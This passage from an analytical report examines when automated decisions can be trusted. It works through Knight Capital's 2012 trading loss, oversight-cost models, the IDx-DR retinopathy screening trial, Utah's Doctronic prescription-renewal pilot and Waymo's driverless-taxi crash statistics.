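P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average size of the harm if it occurs. A runs from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah rate a system on who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override it and how slowly they detect a failure. They then take the highest of the three ratings, because one weak point can let a failure through.

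The formula assumes that only failures cause harm and that the level of automation doesn't change how often the system fails. If every bad output the system carries out does harm, the middle term is the chance that it carries out a bad output. Designers can lower that chance without making the system more accurate, by adding an approval step or a faster way to detect failures.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with an imaginary lender that decides 1,000 applications a month. Its software fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. If 85% of failures cause harm, the lender loses an average of $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, it loses $225,000, although the software fails just as often.

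They also apply the formula to Knight, but most of the values are estimates rather than facts from the SEC's investigation.

| Quantity | Value used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $440 million | The SEC found more than $460 million |
| Level of automation | 0.9 | Estimate by Srivastava and Sah |
| Chance that the failure becomes harm | 0.9 | Set equal to the level of automation |
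| Size of the harm | $500 million | Their estimate of the maximum exposure |
| Chance of failure per deployment | 0.98 | Calculated from the four values above |
| Expected loss with a five-minute halt and human approval of unusual orders | $74 million | Illustration that assumes the chance of harm falls to 0.15 |
| Expected loss with better testing | $45 million | Illustration that assumes the chance of failure falls to 0.1 |

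The 0.98 is the least reliable figure in the table. It comes from dividing $440 million by the product of 0.9 and $500 million. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, the same calculation gives 1.02, which is impossible for a probability. The calculation also treats one actual loss as an average over many deployments, including all the uneventful ones, so it can't establish that failure was nearly certain.

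The argument for better controls doesn't depend on that figure. If only one deployment in 1,000 fails this badly, the firm makes 100 a year, and the other values are unchanged, the expected loss is $45 million a year. Lowering the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15 would reduce that loss by $37.5 million. Srivastava and Sah suggest that oversight might cost $1 million to $5 million a year, so it would still be worth buying.

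A halt mainly makes harm smaller, but in the illustration it makes harm less likely. At Knight's average rate of loss, a halt after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million. A firm with such a halt would lose roughly that much whenever the fault occurred, whereas in the illustration it has a 15% chance of losing $500 million. The average losses are not far apart, but a firm is much more likely to survive the smaller, more frequent loss. Srivastava and Sah leave open how the size of the harm varies with automation, which mattered a great deal at Knight.

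### How many decisions to review

A second model addresses how many decisions people should check. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider an AI agent that takes a share a of its actions without review. Reviewing one action costs c. An unreviewed action causes expected harm h if nearly everything else gets reviewed, but the harm grows as the unreviewed share grows, because errors can feed into later actions that nobody checks. The propagation factor β sets how quickly it grows. The average cost per action is:

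T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of review, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. To find the cheapest share, we take the slope of this cost, which is −c + h + 2βha, and set it to zero. This gives:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The slope rises with a, so this point is a minimum. The formula gives a share between 0 and 1 only for intermediate levels of harm. If h is at least as large as c, the organization should review everything. If h is no more than c/(1 + 2β), it should review nothing.

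Darapaneni and colleagues set β at 1.5 and report that an agent should take 78% of its actions without review if its harm per action is a third of the review cost. But their formula gives 67% for that ratio, and 78% for a ratio of 0.3. Their other intermediate result, 8% for a ratio of 0.8, is correct. The table shows the recalculated shares and the average cost per action when a review costs $2.

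| Harm as a fraction of review cost | Best unreviewed share | Cost at the best share | Cost of reviewing everything | Cost of reviewing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | $1.25 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| 0.30 | 78% | $1.46 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| One third | 67% | $1.56 | $2.00 | $1.67 |
| 0.80 | 8% | $1.98 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

Finding the exact optimum saves little in these examples. The optimum costs only four cents less than reviewing nothing at a ratio of 0.3, and two cents less than reviewing everything at 0.8. Misjudging the ratio can cost much more, since an organization that reviews nothing when the ratio is 0.8 pays twice as much as it needs to. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured h or β in a working system, so organizations can use the model to understand why partial review can be best, but not yet to decide how much to review.

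Under the model, a trading firm should not review individual orders. In the earlier example, the expected harm from an order is about a hundredth of a cent, so a $2 review would be worthwhile only if β were in the thousands. That is sensible, since no team could approve 1,500 trades a second, but the model doesn't account for a review stopping a fault that is already running, as one could have at Knight. If someone had checked one trade in 10,000 and been able to halt the router, the first check would have come after about seven seconds, with losses of a little over $1 million at the average pace.

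In this case, the power to halt the system mattered more than the number of checks. Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing position when the market opened, but the router kept trading for 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### Limits that cap the loss

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. If it had, Knight could have avoided most of the damage. Staff had to rely on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

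The final positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight lost about seven cents per dollar of position, so stopping at $2 million would have cost roughly $140,000. Even if the halt had taken a minute to work, the loss would have been about $10 million. These are rough averages. The loss per dollar would probably have been lower with a smaller position, because Knight's own trading moved prices.

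Such a limit reduces the cost of an error, and so raises the acceptable error rate, but it does not make the system more reliable. The eighth server would still have had the wrong code and sent bad orders. Suppose a second technician charges $500 to check an installation and always finds a missed server. If a missed server costs $460 million, the check is worthwhile when the chance of one is above about one in 920,000. If the limit reduces the cost to $140,000, the check is worthwhile only when the chance is above one in 280.

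The limit reduces the evidence needed to skip the check just as sharply. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 2.8 million clean installations without the limit, but only about 840 with it. A busy firm might complete 840 in a few years, but never 2.8 million. A hard limit can therefore make warranted trust achievable when better software alone could not, because without the limit the firm would need 2.8 million clean installations even if the software were perfect.

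A limit has to cover the orders that a fault affects. Knight capped the prices of some orders, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders that caused the losses, because they had arrived before the market opened. Some trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count orders that the exchanges had not yet filled. One group's strategies shut down automatically after reaching a loss limit, so Knight knew how to build such a control but had not applied it to the router.

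Knight had an earlier chance to notice the gap in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices to the market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, an official said that brokers should ask of every component "what safety nets are in place to limit the harm it could cause".

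Stopping a system is safer than restoring an earlier version when the earlier version is the faulty one, because the engineers don't have to know which version is good. Darapaneni and colleagues list automated rollback among the controls that Knight lacked, but removing the new code was a kind of rollback, and it made the failure worse because the older version contained the fault. A halt still leaves the firm with positions to sell, and it will interrupt legitimate business if the limit that triggers it is set too low.

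Hard limits work well in trading because losses build up trade by trade and a computer can measure the position as it grows. Limits offer much less protection when the first error causes all the damage.

### What the law requires

Knight failed even though the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, nearly two years earlier in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with clearly wrong prices or sizes, and duplicate orders. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting mistake he didn't notice.

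In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, responded to incidents and linked its capital limits to automatic controls on orders. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers that a system needs controls to stop it when it behaves abnormally.

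None of the four possible obstacles to deployment stopped Knight from using the router. It was capable enough to win a large volume of business, customers relied on it, and the law allowed it. Knight overtrusted the router by deploying it without evidence that a faulty installation couldn't ruin the firm. The SEC responded by insisting on limits and supervision, but it didn't require brokers to prove that their routers almost never fail.

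The market access rule remains the main US requirement for these controls. SEC staff published guidance on it in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor DFIN, describes the rule's purpose as reducing erroneous trades.

In the European Union, the main law is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). Article 17 and its technical standards govern firms that use algorithmic trading, according to Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026). According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic even when people intervene, as long as an algorithm sets any part of the order for purposes other than routing or post-trade processing. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a person approve each order.

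Regulators have found that these rules are difficult to apply consistently. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* recounts how they reviewed firms' use of pre-trade controls after prices on Nordic markets plunged suddenly in a 2022 flash crash. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing for national supervisors on pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing, which also touches on the growing use of AI in trading (ESMA, 2026). The briefing is not binding, but a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a guide to what supervisors expect.

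## Medical decisions: eye screening and repeat prescriptions

Hard limits on losses are less useful in medicine than in trading, because a single missed disease or dangerous prescription can do all the harm at once. Companies that want to automate medical decisions have therefore excluded the patients and choices for which a mistake would be worst. This can work, as a test for diabetic eye disease shows, but Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals shows how hard it is to decide what to exclude.

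### An eye test with two answers

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. It usually develops over years, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software generates a recommendation either to see an eye specialist or to return for another test in 12 months.

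In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. After a short training course, clinic staff photographed the patients' eyes. Certified photographers then took more detailed images, which a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded. Patients counted as having the disease if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or diabetic swelling at the center of the retina.

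Of the 819 patients with complete results, about 24% had the disease. IDx-DR referred 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). These figures include a small adjustment for the way the trial recruited high-risk patients. The targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. About 4% of patients got no result because their photographs weren't good enough.

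The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients with usable photographs, in a clinic where 10% have the disease and in one where 24% do, as in the trial.

| Result per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 24% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 87 | 209 |
| Missed | 13 | 31 |
| Referred without the disease | 84 | 71 |
| Correctly told to return in a year | 816 | 689 |

In the first clinic, almost half of the people referred don't have the disease. The trial's 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the clinic could miss between 9 and 18 patients who do.

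When a screening test misses one case in eight, each miss usually delays the diagnosis rather than preventing it, because a patient whose disease persists will probably have another test a year later. If the errors in the two years were independent, the two tests together would miss fewer than 2% of cases. The errors probably aren't independent, since damage that is hard to see one year may be hard to see the next, but the second test still helps.

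Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on what care patients would get without the machine. If all 1,000 patients in the first clinic would otherwise see an eye specialist who never made mistakes, the machine would save 829 appointments and miss 13 people, or about 64 appointments saved per miss. If an appointment costs $200, the machine is worth using only if the average miss does less than about $13,000 of harm. Including the price of the test would lower that limit.

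But when the FDA authorized the device, it said that about half of people with diabetes didn't see an eye doctor every year. If only half the patients in this clinic would see the perfect specialist, 50 of the 100 people with the disease would go undetected that year. Testing everyone with the machine would miss 13. This comparison makes the machine look much better, though it assumes that people who would have seen a specialist are no worse off relying on the test instead.

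The FDA also excluded patients for whom a missed diagnosis would be more dangerous or the photographs harder to interpret. These patients include pregnant women, people with persistent vision loss or floaters, and people who have had laser treatment or eye surgery. A negative result does not rule out other eye diseases, such as glaucoma.

A referral helps only if the patient keeps the appointment. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those who got an ordinary referral. Of those with an abnormal automated result, 64% went on to see an eye care provider, and the rest did not get the follow-up they needed.

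Few clinics took up this kind of test at first. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found 15,097 claims for automated retinopathy tests among about 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. The tests had their own billing code only from 2021. By then, the FDA had already accepted the test's accuracy and allowed its sale, so clinics were probably not waiting for more evidence of accuracy. Payment, equipment and the work of adding a test to a busy visit more likely explain the low uptake, although the claims data can't separate these from doctors' reluctance to rely on the result.

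### Which prescriptions the machine may renew

Doctronic, a health technology company, applied to Utah to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor's approval. Utah law didn't allow this, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a limited trial. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

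Patients first prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can send the prescription to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor to take over.

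The software may renew about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It also can't renew controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

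These limits reduce the harm from errors in several ways. A doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose, and the patient has usually taken it before. A short renewal gives someone another chance to notice a problem within months. Excluding controlled substances removes the strongest reason people have to deceive the software.

The remaining list included some dangerous drugs. Flecainide, which controls abnormal heart rhythms, can itself cause a fatal one. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and a later doctor's visit can't reverse a major brain hemorrhage. Wrongly refusing to renew either of these two drugs can also do harm, because a patient who stops taking it may have a stroke.

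After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs from the list. For the blood thinners, it proposed screening for signs of bleeding before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. In the same memorandum, the office argued that access to full medical records would add little safety because the list already excluded the drugs for which recent clinical data matter most. But the proposed laboratory checks suggest that some of those drugs were still on the list.

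### Review that decreases in stages

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterward. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Regulators have also given driverless vehicles conditional permission.

By the rule of three, 250 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. With about 190 drugs on the list, they would also average little more than one patient per drug. The signed agreement counts patients across the whole list, although *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would give much better evidence about the rarer drugs.

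The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, which it later allowed to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

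Doctronic's results would not have met that standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For 97%, either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The software referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

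At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would still lack support after the second review. Another 87 patients would wait for a doctor when they could have had their renewal at once. In its data sheet, the state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The caution is reasonable as long as doctors answer quickly, since a delay could leave someone without medicine.

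The method behind the 97% figure favored the software. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second review of the approved cases might also have found mistakes. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, they might never learn of it.

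However, not all of the software's disagreements with doctors are errors. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors differ on 9% of cases, no software can agree with both of them on those cases. For some of these cases, only the patient's later health can show which decision was right. The state has started an independent evaluation.

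Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in its first phase. Doctronic's software was therefore making recommendations rather than autonomous decisions, and nobody yet had a record of how patients fared without a doctor's check. Utah had removed the legal barrier to the trial, but full autonomy still required evidence.

### Why the record must count mistakes that doctors catch

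Suppose the software wrongly recommends renewal in 3% of cases and doctors catch 90% of those mistakes. Only 0.3% of patients then get a prescription they shouldn't have, and there is a 47% chance that none of the first 250 patients does. A state that looked only at what reached the pharmacy could conclude that the software was almost perfect and withdraw the doctors, which would raise the rate of wrong prescriptions tenfold, to 3%.

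Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem "masking" and argues that a machine's permission to act alone should rest on its results before anyone corrects them. Corrected results reflect both the machine's ability and the reviewer's diligence, and only the machine's ability remains when the reviewer leaves. Masking can also hide a decline, because a machine that gets worse will look as good as before if its reviewers work harder.

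In Azevedo's model, if r is the machine's recorded success rate before correction and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the success rate after correction is r + (1 − r)c. In his example, r is 0.667 and c is 0.7, so the corrected rate is 0.9. This is 1.35 times the original rate, which he interprets as the system appearing 35% more competent than it is. That somewhat overstates the effect, because his score discounts old evidence and the machine's true success rate in the example is 0.8. Correction would raise that rate to 0.94, an increase of about 18%.

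Utah collects both kinds of evidence. The 91% agreement rate measures the software's decisions before doctors correct them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious incidents after about three months, a result that reflects the software and doctors together. It is good for the patients in the trial but weak evidence for moving to the next phase. The office also has Doctronic's analysis of the disagreements, which is more useful because it estimates the harm the software's mistakes could have caused. The analysis rates none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

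Even the rate before correction can mislead if doctors see the software's recommendation first, because automation bias may lead them to accept it. A stronger test would have doctors decide some cases without seeing the recommendation, using information they collected themselves.

Azevedo also calculates what share of the work people must review to reach a chosen level of quality. It equals the gap between the target and the software's accuracy, r, divided by (1 − r)c, where c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the software is right 97% of the time, doctors catch 90% of its errors and the target is 99%, they must check about 74% of renewals before release. Checking 5–10% afterward, as Utah plans to do in the final phase, can't provide that protection. It can help show whether the software is getting worse, but that may take a while. If doctors check 50 renewals in a month when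 the error rate is 3%, the sample has about a one-in-five chance of containing no errors. Azevedo's paper rests on theory and mostly simulated cases, but this part of the argument uses only simple probability.

### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the trial only after it launched. It argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on poor treatment for months or years.

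The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that doctors were approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals. The doctors' approval of every renewal answers the demand for an immediate suspension, but not the board's worry about what happens once advance review ends. For that stage, the state relies on the software to ask the right questions and on doctors at the regular visits to catch whatever it misses.

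The missing medical record makes this harder. The prescription database lists the drugs a patient has received but doesn't reliably show whether the patient's kidneys are failing or whether a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that ordinary renewals often involve no better information. Busy clinics approve many requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. Requiring full records could also exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

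The office accepted that its comparison was imperfect. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and a patient's history matters most in long-term disease. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but allow them to decline both.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also requires "judgment, context, and accountability". Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has replied that the software makes more checks than a typical doctor's visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Politico, as cited by Becker's Hospital Review. Nothing published supports the safety claim. Before the trial, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. However, both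 founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs.

A better argument for the trial is that people are harmed when they run out of medicine. Researchers have associated failure to take prescribed drugs with about 125,000 US deaths a year. But difficulty getting a renewal is only one reason people don't take their drugs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefit. If the software mostly serves people who would have renewed anyway, it will save them time but prevent few of those deaths.

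In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers most of the listed drugs low risk but warns of "scope creep". Utah's later decisions support her concern. The state had four such pilots by October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One, from Nolla Health, can write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Acne is a modest place to start, but a first prescription lacks one of the main protections of a renewal, that a doctor has already chosen the drug.

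Federal law, which Utah can't waive, could still stop these trials. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) has called for a suspension during a review of whether the renewal systems are legal and safe. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Who pays for a mistake

The state's waiver protects Doctronic from certain licensing penalties, but injured patients can still sue the company. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must also cover claims against the state agencies involved. The state agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role is to appear as the named prescriber. That doctor may never have seen the patient's case, which makes the company's own responsibility more important.

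Doctronic has said its malpractice insurance holds the software to the same standard as a doctor. But in May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that, under the company's posted terms, it could not "be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also limited damages on each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah later included changes to clarify liability in its list of improvements to the trial.

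A cap like that gives the company less reason to pay for checks. Suppose a doctor's review costs $5 and always catches an error, and a wrong renewal does $50,000 of harm. The review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above one in 10,000, but a company that could lose only $200 would save money by skipping it unless the chance was above one in 40.

Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) argued in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that the creator of an autonomous system should accept liability for harm from its results when clinics use it properly and for its approved purpose. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the eye test IDx-DR, and the company carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has also called on developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure themselves against it. Even if a developer accepts liability, a clinic that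 tests a patient excluded from the approved use may be responsible for the result, and a patient whose disease the software missed must still prove that the miss caused the harm.

Insurers cover some autonomous medical decisions in 2026, as these policies show, but a clinic or developer can't assume that its ordinary insurance does. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader AI exclusion for some professional liability policies. Malpractice insurance is usually separate from general liability, so a buyer has to check the wording of each policy. Mello told Stanford Law School that courts have yet to work out how malpractice law applies to software that makes its own decisions, mostly because few patients have brought such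 claims. Insurers therefore have to set prices with little record of the software's errors or what they cost in court.

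## Driverless taxis: a good average record and rare situations

Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, whereas prescription software has almost no record of acting alone. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US fleet, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable city streets. But in November 2026, California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways because they kept entering lanes closed for construction.

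### The 275-million-mile calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The calculation applies the rule of three to miles. For 95% confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, it must drive n miles without a death, where:

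(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

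The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths to measure its death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

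Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They recommended new testing methods and regulations that could change with the technology.

Waymo began carrying passengers before it had driven enough miles to demonstrate its cars' safety from their road record alone. It relied on simulation, engineering analysis and smaller road trials to decide that the cars were safe enough to start, then collected the rest of the evidence in service. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes about 16 months. Other people on the road were exposed to whatever risk the cars posed while Waymo gathered this evidence.

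### Waymo's record and the human baseline

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58). Three is a small count, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that count is about nine, which is still 85% below the human figure.

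Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, it gives more weight to the human crash rate in the places where its own cars drive most. Finally, it raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

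Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so if people fail to report some of those crashes too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The method also can't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

A driverless car has no driver to injure and may carry nobody between trips, so empty seats could account for some of the reduction in injuries. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were 82% less common than for human drivers, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction.

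A more basic criticism is that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the bar "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If nearly all miles are driven sober, the death rate for sober drivers is roughly 0.64 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 466 million miles without a death to show that it matches this rate.

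The right baseline depends on what the taxi replaces. Even a mediocre driverless taxi is an improvement for someone who would otherwise drive home drunk, but for someone who would have called a human taxi driver, the fair comparison is with that driver, who is usually sober and experienced. Waymo accepts that these comparisons would be useful but says no public data show how many miles taxi drivers or sober drivers cover. It has instead worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, its cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

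### A second count, by insurers' researchers

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published a separate comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles, and uses crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

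Companies have to report much smaller collisions than human drivers do. Until the rules changed in 2025, scraping a car's underside while entering a parking lot counted as a crash. The IIHS researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

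This method depends on judgment, but the judgment would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, more than three times as many as the researchers found. The comparison is also biased in favor of human drivers, who leave about half of their crashes unreported, according to an IIHS estimate.

| | Waymo's count | IIHS's count |
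|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes included | Any reported injury | Serious enough for a person to report to the police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Overall difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
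| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher |

The overall rates measure different things, but IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two studies agree much less on individual cities. San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the company's own count but one of its two worst in IIHS's. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain the weak result there. Waymo's weighting toward dense districts probably contributes to the difference too, because it raises the human crash rate used for comparison. In Austin, the IIHS sample was small. The evidence that Waymo crashes less often overall is therefore strong, but neither study ranks cities reliably.

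IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies didn't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the federal reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Deaths, and crashes that weren't the car's fault

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its vehicles haven't driven far enough for a difference to be detectable. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths, so even if Waymo had none, it would fall just short of the 95% standard. The national rate is also hard to compare with Waymo's data because it counts people killed on all roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash on a surface street.

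The low number of serious injuries is encouraging, since many crashes that cause serious injuries could have killed someone. But it is indirect evidence about deaths, because a machine could in principle have few serious crashes and still have unusually deadly ones. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulation's accuracy.

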